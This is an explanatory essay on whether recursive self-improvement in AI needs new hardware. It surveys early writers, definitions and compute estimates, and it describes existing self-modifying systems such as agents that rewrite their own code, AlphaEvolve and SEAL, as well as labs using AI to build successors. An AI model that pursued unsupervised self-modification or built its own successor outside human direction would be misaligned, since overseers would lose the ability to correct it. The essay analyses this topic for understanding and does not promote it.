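# Does self-improving AI need new hardware? Computing power, neural networks, quantum computers and nanotechnology

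## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system improves AI, and the improved system makes the next improvement. A system in this loop may rewrite its own code, alter its own training or build its successor, and an AI that does any of these is called self-modifying. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed the idea since the 1960s, and by 2026 the companies that build the largest AI models were publishing figures on how much AI speeds up their own research. Many people still think that AI able to improve itself without human help is far off. They believe that today's computers are too weak and that self-improving AI must wait for advances in quantum computing, nanotechnology and neural networks.

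Written out as an argument, the opinion has four steps:

1. An AI that improves itself with no human help needs far more computing power than exists.
2. Ordinary chips running neural networks of the present kind cannot supply that power.
3. Quantum computing, nanotechnology and better neural networks can supply it, so they must come first.
4. These technologies are immature, so self-improving AI is far off.

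The argument depends mostly on step 2, which has to rule out the chips that exist now, a larger stock of ordinary chips, a longer wait and better software on the same machines. Step 3 has a gap, because a technology that could supply the computing power may not be the only one that could. The conclusion is about dates, which a shortage of computing power does not determine by itself. Several of the writers who first described the shortage expected engineers to end it within a few decades.

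### Networks, chips and compute

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of many simple units that loosely resemble brain cells. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a *weight*, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function to further units. The weights hold what the network has learned, and *training* sets them. The network makes a prediction, and a training program measures the error, works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, and shifts each weight slightly in that direction. The models behind today's chatbots repeat this cycle over trillions of words and word fragments.

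Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. One such operation on decimal numbers is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). In the simplest designs, a network uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition for every word fragment, so a network with a billion weights performs about two billion FLOP per fragment. Training roughly triples that, because the program must also trace the error back through the network.

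FLOP measure the size of a job, and FLOP/s measure a machine's speed. A job of 10^20 FLOP takes about 28 hours on a machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s. A machine a thousand times slower takes about three years but gives the same answer, provided it has enough memory.

Most of the multiplications in a network do not depend on one another, so a chip can perform thousands of them at once. Graphics processing units (GPUs), first designed to draw images on screens, work this way. Companies now link tens of thousands of GPUs or similar chips for a single training run.

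*Compute* means the amount of calculation available or used. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several uses of it in AI research. *Training compute* is used for the final training of a model, *experimental compute* for trial runs that test research ideas, and *inference compute* for running a finished model. An AI that did AI research would need inference compute to think, experimental compute to test its ideas, and training compute to turn the successful ideas into a new model. A shortage of any one could hold up self-improvement, and saying only that computers are too weak doesn't make clear which is short.

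AI can also improve through better software, without new chips. Cunningham and colleagues define *algorithmic efficiency* as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If a new method reaches the same level with half the FLOP, algorithmic efficiency has doubled.

### The sources of the argument

The idea of the loop goes back to Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Hardware plays no part in this reasoning. However, Cunningham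 and colleagues point out that the explosion might not happen if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if the loop runs short of an input the machine cannot replace.

Good considered what hardware the first ultraintelligent machine would need. Good expected that computers would soon send pulses perhaps a million times faster than the brain does. But the human cortex has billions of neurons, each with thousands of connections, and they work in parallel "to an extent out of all proportion to any existing computer". Good therefore thought it "fairly probable" that the machine would have to be "ultraparallel", with millions of units working simultaneously. Good added that a computer made of reliable parts might need far fewer operations than the brain, because neurons are unreliable and some of the brain's activity must go to redundancy. Good's conclusions leave out this reservation.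 There, Good wrote that the machine "will need to be ultraparallel" and that its makers will probably use a very large artificial neural net, perhaps with microscopic radio transmitters to connect the units.

Good called for both neural networks and a new kind of miniature parallel hardware sixty years ago. Present-day AI has both, since it consists of very large neural networks running on highly parallel chips, though it doesn't use the radios he described. He also thought the ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive in the twentieth century, which it did not.

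The fear that hardware might fall hopelessly short appears in an essay by the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, described several routes to greater-than-human intelligence and held that all but the biological one depend on better computer hardware. The essay recounts a 1992 workshop at which the participants tried to compare computers with the brain:

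- A minority put the largest computers of the day within a factor of a thousand of it.
- Most agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would draw level in ten to forty years.
- Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion.

Vinge wrote that if that last group was right, the runaway might never happen. In that case, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because no machine could take over the design work needed for further progress. This is the early argument closest to the modern claim, because without strong enough hardware there would be no machine to design stronger hardware. But Vinge did not share this pessimism and expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030.

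Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who did much to spread the phrase "recursive self-improvement", shifted attention from the machine to its design. Yudkowsky used the term *seed AI*, which a later text quoted in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) defines as an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". A seed AI need not be very capable at the start, but it must be able to work on itself. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) lists reasons why AI might pass far beyond the human level, and quickly, including self-improvement and, as a separate item, "the ability to add hardware computing power". In this scheme, extra hardware is a further source of growth, and self-improvement can begin without it. A 2013 text by Yudkowsky, also in Cunningham's survey, treats more computing power, faster computers and improved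 algorithms as alternative ways an AI could invest in its own thinking.

Nanotechnology became part of the claim through writers who wanted to know what would come after the conventional chip. In a chapter of the widely read book *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2005) described how machines would match the computing capacity of the brain. He named three-dimensional molecular computing as the successor to the flat chip and called carbon nanotubes "still the best bet". Quantum computing comes last in the chapter's list of candidates, after DNA, light and the spin of electrons. The book also proposes using nanotechnology to scan the brain with tiny robots so that engineers can copy its methods. Kurzweil thus tied machine intelligence closely to molecular nanotechnology (the proposed building of machines and computers by placing individual atoms or molecules),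 but did not make it depend on quantum computers. An objection based on quantum computing appears in the book only among the criticisms he set out to answer.

Other writers gave quantum computers a larger role. In *A path to AI*, Dronic (2017) wrote that researchers had devised the main learning algorithms in the 1970s and 1980s, but that the algorithms gave impressive results only once GPUs and very large data sets became available. Dronic extrapolated that a major breakthrough in AI "would require a major breakthrough in hardware design". Dronic expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2021 and thought that stacking them in layers would help no more than stacking vacuum tubes had in the 1950s. Dronic therefore suggested that quantum computing "could be" the technology that sustains progress.

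The extrapolation rests on one case, and later developments have weakened it. METR, an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, observed in a note on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues that AI capabilities had grown rapidly over the previous five years. Quantum computers did not contribute to that growth. Wands (2025) concedes in a popular essay, *Without Quantum, We Can't Physically Scale*, that quantum machines cannot yet train or run large language models.

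The full argument seems to have no canonical source. The closest is the work of Hugo de Garis, who led research groups that tried to build artificial brains. *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001), a draft of a book about "artilects", machines of godlike intelligence, combines several parts of the argument. Nanotechnology would give neuroscientists the tools to learn how the brain works, while quantum computing and the storage of one bit per atom would provide the computing power. Brain builders would then "probably have all the ingredients" for intelligent and conscious machines. A later conference paper by de Garis with the same title is more definite. It calls nanotechnology the "enabling technology", states that artilects will be quantum devices, and says the whole project depends on knowing how to build brain-like circuits.

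In both texts, however, de Garis describes machines built by human engineers, not machines that improve themselves. These machines would also be trillions of trillions of times more capable than people, which is far more than they would need to do an AI researcher's work. On machines of human ability, the conference paper nearly contradicts the modern claim. De Garis wrote that the best supercomputers were already close to the brain's estimated processing rate but still far from intelligent, because nobody knew how the brain uses its circuits.

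### What counts as recursive self-improvement

The amount of hardware needed for self-improvement depends on what the term means, and people disagree about that. According to METR's note, everyone agrees that it means feedback from the capabilities of AI models to the improvement of those models. Some, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply the term to any such feedback. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for a process that runs without people. Usage varies similarly in older literature. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, surveyed different types of self-improving software and the limits that computation sets on them. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also asks what the "self" is.

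**Any feedback.** The loop exists in this loose sense if a programmer uses an AI model to write part of the code that trains the next model. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI, like most technologies, has had feedback loops for a long time. Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic describes a "prosaic" version in which the productivity of AI laboratories speeds up and the gains compound. None of this requires a new kind of computer, so the claim about missing hardware is false if it refers to this sort of feedback.

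Clark's "maximalist" version is **full autonomy**, an AI able to design its own successor by itself. Marina Favaro and Clark adopted that meaning in 2026, adding that the trend leads there "given enough compute" and that AI had not yet arrived. This meaning best fits the words "without human help" in the popular claim, but it doesn't specify how much hardware is needed, because it leaves out speed. In a set of milestones by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, included in Cunningham's survey, a field of work reaches *adequacy* when machines can just barely keep it going after every human has left, and *supremacy* when it would become more productive if the humans left. An AI research programme at adequacy would be fully autonomous but might be very slow, and slow work can run on modest hardware.

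Other definitions require a large amount of compute. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, also in Cunningham's survey, describe AI that could replace each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This would multiply research effort by 900, so a company with 1,000 researchers would have to run the equivalent of 900,000, and its bill for inference compute would rise in proportion. A single autonomous AI researcher working at human speed might have the same abilities but cost one nine-hundredth as much to run as the 30 faster systems.

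The definition can also include price. Cunningham and colleagues call research *automatable* when AI can make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers "at an equal cost". An AI that did the same research at a hundred times the cost would fail this test, even if it needed no human help. Cheaper chips could let it pass without any change in its abilities.

**Self-sustaining acceleration.** Cunningham and colleagues avoid the disputed term and ask instead whether AI progress could keep speeding up with no growth in outside inputs, such as researchers or training compute. Let *A* stand for algorithmic efficiency. Its growth rate is the improvement made per year divided by the level already reached. Now hold the outside inputs fixed and suppose that *A* rises by 1 percent:

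- If yearly improvements then rise by less than 1 percent, the growth rate falls and progress gradually fizzles out.
- If they rise by exactly 1 percent, growth continues at a steady exponential rate.
- If they rise by more than 1 percent, the growth rate itself goes up, and the acceleration sustains itself for as long as that relation lasts.

A self-improvement loop may accelerate while people are still part of it, and one that runs without them may slow down as good ideas become scarce. The definition also fits oddly with the hardware claim because it holds compute fixed, so progress that speeds up only when better machines arrive from outside does not count as self-sustaining. The amount of compute may still matter, since cleverer AI researchers could add little in a laboratory with too few chips to run experiments. The same paper defines "intelligence explosion" more strictly, as capabilities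 going to infinity in finite time, which can happen in an equation but not in a physical computer of any kind.

Salvaggio's question about the "self" also bears on hardware. If the self is a model's weights and training code, improvement means new software and a new training run on existing machines. If it includes the machines, a complete loop would also have to include designing and manufacturing chips. Good allowed for this wider reading, and suggested that a machine could improve itself "out of all recognition, by acquiring new equipment". The economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek distinguish machines that can carry out all production, which can replicate themselves, from machines that can carry out research, which can improve themselves. The popular claim is about improvement, so an AI that designs better AI would refute it even if human-run factories still made the chips.

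### Three senses of "necessary"

The word "must" in the claim is also ambiguous. It could mean that the goal is impossible without the technology, that nobody could afford to reach the goal by a given date without it, or, loosely, only that the technology would help.

It is hard to prove that self-improving AI is impossible on ordinary chips. Given enough memory and time, any general-purpose computer can carry out any calculation that another computer can, even a quantum one, though some calculations may take an ordinary machine impractically long. A proof would have to show that self-improvement requires a calculation too long for any feasible number of chips to finish. A single working system on ordinary chips would disprove the claim of impossibility. Vinge recognized the difficulty, and mentioned the "farfetched possibility" of a human-level mind that ran on weak hardware but was "literally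 slow".

Vinge then gave a reason to expect otherwise. Finding the right software would probably take many false starts and experiments, so the first self-aware machines would come only after hardware had grown substantially more powerful than the brain. In present terms, the experiments needed to discover a program may take far more compute than running it. This argument is about affordability, so its conclusion can change from year to year with prices and budgets, and it can be tested only if it specifies a date and a price. Good had made a similar calculation, estimating that a simulation of a whole brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. No law of physics ruled this out, but Good doubited that backers would put up more than about £100 million, and suspected that even this sum might be hard to raise "without first building the machine".

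Arguments that new hardware would help AI are often presented as support for the much stronger claim that AI needs it. The title of Wands's essay says that AI cannot physically grow without quantum computing. In the text, Wands predicts that mature quantum computers will complement classical ones without replacing them, and that they could do more work per unit of energy and so reduce the need for cooling. If that is right, quantum computers would make AI cheaper to run, but AI's growth would not depend on them.

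## What can self-modifying AI already do on today's machines?

Engineers have already built AI systems that modify themselves and run on ordinary chips. Some rewrite the program around a language model (the kind of neural network behind chatbots). Others improve the algorithms and circuits that the model runs on, or change the model's weights. A few companies also use AI for much of the work of making their next model. People are still involved in all of these processes. If that were because of a lack of computing power, it would support the claim that self-improving AI needs new hardware.

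### Agents that rewrite their own program

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the *Gödel machine*, a program that can rewrite its own code. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the machine makes a change only after a search for proofs has shown that the change raises its expected utility. Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Every rewrite would then be an improvement by the machine's own measure.

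The condition has also kept the machine theoretical, because such proofs are almost never available. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a testing tool to a program that writes code. The tool should help, but its effect depends on the task and on how the underlying model was trained, and a tool that suits one setup may hinder the model in another. A faster computer could search through more proofs, but it would not supply the mathematical description of how the model reacts to the tool, which a proof about the tool has to start from.

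Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the proof with a test. Their Darwin Gödel Machine works on *coding agents*, programs that give a language model instructions and tools so that it can read, write and run code by itself. The first agent had only two tools, one for typing commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. The loop runs as follows:

1. Score the first agent on a set of programming tasks and put it in an archive.
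2. Choose a parent agent from the archive.
3. Give the records of the parent's failures to a separate language model, which proposes one general improvement.
4. Let the parent make this change to its own code. The result is a child agent.
5. Test the child on ten tasks, and on more if it does well.
6. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. Then return to step 2.

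In step 2 the program draws parents at random, but with unequal chances. If an agent solves a share *a* of the tasks and has *n* working children, its chance of selection is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*).

A childless agent that solves half the tasks gets a weight of 0.5, about ten times the weight of a childless agent that solves a fifth. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, and it is about as likely to be picked as a parent as the weaker agent, if that one is still childless. Weak agents therefore keep being picked, and some become useful ancestors. The line that led to the best agent on one benchmark passed through two versions that scored worse than their parents.

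That benchmark was SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source software. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks, compared with 20 percent for the first. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents had acquired more precise editing tools and now made several attempts at a task and picked the best. These changes also helped a newer model. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the older Claude model used during the run with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent scored 19 percent on SWE-bench and the best one 59.5 percent.

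In a control run, the original agent made all the modifications, and progress soon tapered off. This is some evidence for a real loop, in which better agents were also better at modifying agents.

One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, which paid for access to commercial language models over the internet. Much of that probably went on testing, since testing a single agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. Sixty Polyglot tasks with a cheaper model cost about $5.

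The language model stayed the same throughout. An agent that can rewrite any program could in principle rewrite the one that trains its model, but Zhang and colleagues left that for later because training is expensive and complicated. Compute did limit the experiment here, because producing a new large model in each of the 80 rounds would have taken 80 training runs. People also set fixed rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive.

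Later systems relax some of these restrictions. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes Hyperagents, a 2026 system in which the agents can also edit the procedure that produces the modifications. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers two more: the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its whole line of descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task.

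### AI that improves the algorithms and chips it runs on

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system rewrites other programs, including some that its own language models depend on. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), two Gemini models propose changes to a program, a fast one for breadth and a stronger one for depth. An automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version. The better versions go into a database and serve as starting points for further changes. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) likens this to natural selection and notes that the user usually has to provide the evaluator.

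Google has used the results in several places:

- A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers, on average, 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources worldwide.
- A better way of splitting up large matrix multiplications made one routine in Gemini's training 23 percent faster and cut the total training time by 1 percent.
- A rewritten arithmetic circuit, with unnecessary bits removed, went into the design of a coming Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Google's own AI chip.

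The 23 percent speedup of the routine cut the training time by only 1 percent because the routine accounted for only about a twentieth of that time. Gemini thus helped speed up the training of Gemini, which is recursive self-improvement in the loose sense. The feedback is weak, however, because halving the training time would take about 69 successive savings of 1 percent.

Google DeepMind has not published the price of a run. The scheduling rule very probably saved many times its cost, because 0.7 percent of Google's computers is a lot of hardware and the rule had been in use for more than a year by May 2025. The automated experiments also saved labour, taking days where experts had needed weeks.

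A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) called the system a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. In two days, the system had also found better rules for deciding what to keep in a computer's fast memory, while earlier human efforts had taken months. Better chips from such work would also improve AI, though more slowly than better software would.

AlphaEvolve needs an automatic score for every candidate program. Speed and the number of steps in a calculation are easy to measure, but nobody has a comparable way to score whether a research question is worth asking, and a larger computer would not provide one.

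### Models that write their own weight updates

A language model normally stops learning when its makers finish training it. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system that lets a model take part in its own further training. SEAL uses two nested loops.

In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a *self-edit*, here a list of statements that follow from the passage. A training program then trains the model on that list. To use less computing power, the program keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. The updated model then answers questions about the passage without the passage in its input.

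The outer loop teaches the model to write better self-edits. For each of 50 passages, the program tries five self-edits, keeps the one that led to the best answers, and trains the model to produce more like it. Zweiger and colleagues ran this loop twice on a model with seven billion weights. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly afterwards, both when it learned one passage at a time and when it learned 200 together.

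| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and the model's own statements, before the outer loop | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| The passage and the model's own statements, after the outer loop (SEAL) | 47.0 | 43.8 |

The small model learned to write study material for itself that worked slightly better than material from GPT-4.1, a far larger model. But more rounds of the outer loop brought diminishing returns, so the improvement soon levelled off.

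In a second experiment, a model with one billion weights chose the settings for its own training on visual puzzles. Its choices led to a correct answer 72.5 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent before the outer loop. This result is less impressive than it seems, because the test had only eight puzzles, which Zweiger and colleagues had selected because they were solvable with the right settings. With the best settings people had devised, the model solved all eight.

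The experiments with passages ran on only two GPUs. The puzzles needed one, and the outer loop took two to three hours. Each self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate because the program has to retrain and test a model every time. That is slow for this type of training.

SEAL's main weakness is forgetting. As the model absorbed new passages, its answers about earlier ones gradually got worse, a familiar obstacle to continual learning. SEAL also needs ready-made questions for every passage, so people still supply the measure of success. The model has only narrow control over its own training, too. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up to SEAL, notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program. In practice, both systems let the model choose only training data and a few settings, and a fixed procedure controls the rest of the training.

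### Laboratories where AI helps build its successor

The largest loop involves whole companies. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark's *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. It also reports that the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

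Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it is based on the number of lines of code and not their quality. In a poll of 130 research staff in March 2026, the median estimate was that AI had raised their output about fourfold, and the company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

Even a large speedup in coding produces a much smaller speedup in the whole process. If coding were half of the work and became eight times faster, the whole process would be only about 1.8 times faster. This is Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the overall speedup. Anthropic has already run into this limit, since people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

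In one recurring test of Claude's research ability, the company also has it speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the original program was, so the comparison between models is more informative than the number 52.

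In a longer project, a team of Claude agents worked on whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success was measured by how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in compute, or roughly $22 an hour. People had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

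The evidence on judgement is weaker. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked Claude models to suggest the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion over the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

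OpenAI similarly reported in July 2026 that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and had saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) say in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that OpenAI's 81-page technical description of GPT-5.6 does not include this claim.

Anthropic says people still contribute mainly "research taste": choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends. It also says that a shortage of chips or electricity might stall progress in general, and that if AI could one day do all the research, the pace would depend on how much compute the AI had and how efficiently it used it.

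### A shortage of compute or of ability?

The length of the tasks AI can finish is one way to measure what is missing. METR's *time horizon* is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Anthropic, it rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later, and METR put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and well specified, and that the human times are for someone new to the project.

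OpenAI's internal data from 2026 are far less impressive, with models reaching an 80 percent success rate only on research tasks that would take a human up to about 15 minutes. Part of the difference comes from the stricter standard, and part from the type of task. But even an 80 percent success rate is low for work with many steps. If a project has ten such steps, each dependent on the last, a model that does not notice its mistakes will finish it correctly about one time in nine.

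Kirgis and colleagues tested longer research directly, using what they call *shadow evaluations*. They give an agent the central question of a strong paper that is not yet public, so the agent can't look up the answer. The researchers who wrote the paper, having already spent months on the question, then grade the agent's attempt as they would a conference submission.

One of the two papers was about the personas language models can adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data differ from the data a model expects. For each, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for the language model, further credit for GPUs and full web access. The graders gave the agents' papers a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

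The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments without help, and one of them repaired four rented GPU machines that kept crashing. Their first ideas also resembled the human authors' ideas, but they dropped the ambitious ones after quick tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. An AI reviewer rejected every draft over about fifteen rounds of revision, and both agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again with a new approach.

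Both agents used nearly all of the time but left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues then repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, which spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. Its paper had most of the same faults.

Kirgis and colleagues conclude that more time and computing resources would not have changed the results much. The human authors had helped to set the budgets, and their main objections concerned the choice of experiments and data. But some details suggest that more resources might have helped. In pilot runs where the model did not reason at length before acting, the agents wrote worse papers, so inference compute did improve quality somewhat. GPT-5.6 Sol had spent most of its money before it tried its best idea on a larger scale. The human authors had also used far more GPU time for their own papers than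 the agents did.

The evidence is also thin, with two research questions and five runs, two of them pilots. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the project's leaders disclose that they were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The project could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited that model's abilities in advanced AI research. It is also unclear how much of the work at AI companies is as open-ended as the research in this study. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude already does this well.

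Comparing costs is another way to tell whether agents are limited by compute or by ability. If agents could do the research but needed too much compute, they would cost more than people. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50 percent time horizon for about 3 percent of what a person would cost. It says this share has not risen as models have improved, and that bills have grown because the tasks are longer. The philosopher Toby Ord is more cautious, arguing that if costs grow faster than time horizons, part of the apparent progress comes only from spending more on compute.

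METR (2026) considers money a more natural scale than time for comparing agents with people. Its *expenditure horizon* is the amount of spending at which solving a problem with agents becomes more expensive than solving it with people. For AI research, the calculation has to include wages, the cost of running the AI and the compute for experiments. The early results, which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* calls underwhelming, come from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The company Prime Intellect reports that its agents beat a human baseline in the same contest, so agents can apparently produce good results there even if they are not a cheap way to get them. This does not contradict Redwood Research's estimate, which is about tasks that models can already do half the time.

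In open-ended research, AI agents seem to fall short mostly because of limited ability. The agents in the shadow evaluations made poor choices even though they had money or time left over. Compute matters more for kinds of self-modification that nobody has tried at full scale, such as a Darwin Gödel Machine that retrains its own large model in every round.

Developers improve a model's abilities partly by spending more compute on its training. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable automatic judge of research could serve as a training signal and bring quick progress. Their AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human graders found, but both papers were bad, so the test did not show whether the reviewers would recognise a good one. Anthropic thinks research judgement may improve as other skills have, but allows that it might not come from more compute and data. In that case,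 faster machines alone would not be enough, and AI would need a new idea, perhaps a different network design.

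## How much computing power would full self-improvement need?

Nobody has built an AI that does all of its own research, so nobody can measure how much compute one would use. The human brain is the only system known to do research unaided, and most estimates start from it. Some give a speed, in FLOP/s, enough to do the brain's work at the brain's pace. Others give a total amount of computation, in FLOP, enough to train a network to do that work.

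### Running: the speed of a brain

Hans Moravec, whose forecast most people at Vinge's 1992 workshop shared, started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, scaled it up to the whole brain:

1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each one signals changes of light in a small patch of the image, which amounts to a million detections of edges and movement per image.
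2. The retina processes about ten images a second.
3. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for one such detection, so matching the retina takes 10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions a second.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10^14 instructions a second.

Moravec checked the result against Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and ran at about a thirtieth of this speed. He thought Kasparov could plausibly use a thirtieth of his brain's power on chess, which would explain why the two were so evenly matched. The check is weak, since a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible. The scaling step is also uncertain. In an earlier version, which Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he scaled up by the number of neurons instead of size and got 10^13.

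Kurzweil used the same method with other parts of the brain. *The Singularity Is Near* estimates that locating sounds as well as a person does takes 10^11 calculations a second. The regions that do this contain at least 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons, so the whole brain would need about 10^14. A simulation of part of the cerebellum gave a whole-brain estimate of 10^15, and Kurzweil adopted 10^16 to be safe.

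In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom considered the more demanding goal of copying a particular brain in software. The computing power needed depends on how much detail the copy has to include. They estimated that a network of simple neurons that exchange pulses would need about 10^18 FLOP/s, a model of the electrical activity within each cell about 10^22, and a simulation of individual molecules about 10^43. A machine that only had to match a person's abilities could leave out much of what makes one brain differ from another.

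Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, wanted to know what computing speed would be enough for any task the brain can do. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating this speed. He gave most weight to a count of the signals between brain cells. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each neuron probably fires once every one to ten seconds, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought that learning and the brain's other signalling processes would probably fit within the same range.

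The other methods gave these results:

- **Scaling up from a known part.** Carlsmith objected that Moravec's retina only detects edges and motion, while a real one also anticipates movement and adapts to the light. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more fully need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. The brain is between 10^3 and 10^6 times larger, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, so this approach gives 10^16 to 10^20. A similar calculation from image-recognition networks gives 10^13 to 3 × 10^17.
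- **Physical limits.** Erasing a bit of information costs a minimum amount of energy, the Landauer limit. An ideal computer with the brain's power supply could do at most about 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOP/s. The brain may not work by anything like ordinary FLOP, so this is not a strict ceiling on what a computer would need.
- **Communication.** One comparison of how fast brains and chips move information suggests 10^14 FLOP/s or less, and another 10^16 to 3 × 10^17. Carlsmith did not check either.

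Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough, given the right software, and saw a less than 10 percent chance that the task requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s. Less than 10^15 might also be enough. Carlsmith compared the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which gives a sufficient number of bricks but doesn't show whether fewer would work.

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. On Carlsmith's central estimate, one H100 is fast enough to do the brain's work, and at the top of his main range, a hundred would be needed. Memory is a tighter constraint. Storing one byte for each of 10^14 synapses would fill the memory of about 1,250 H100s, and 10^15 synapses would need ten times as many. Companies already use larger computers than this for training.

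### Training: from one lifetime to all of evolution

A computer that can run a mind may still be far too slow to train one. Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra therefore used the brain to estimate training compute in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Her target was "transformative AI" (TAI), a model whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A self-improving AI researcher is a different target, but it would probably need comparable abilities.

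The cheapest of Cotra's *anchors*, or biological reference points, is the computation in one person's brain from birth to the age of about 32. That is 10^9 seconds at 10^15 FLOP/s:

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP.

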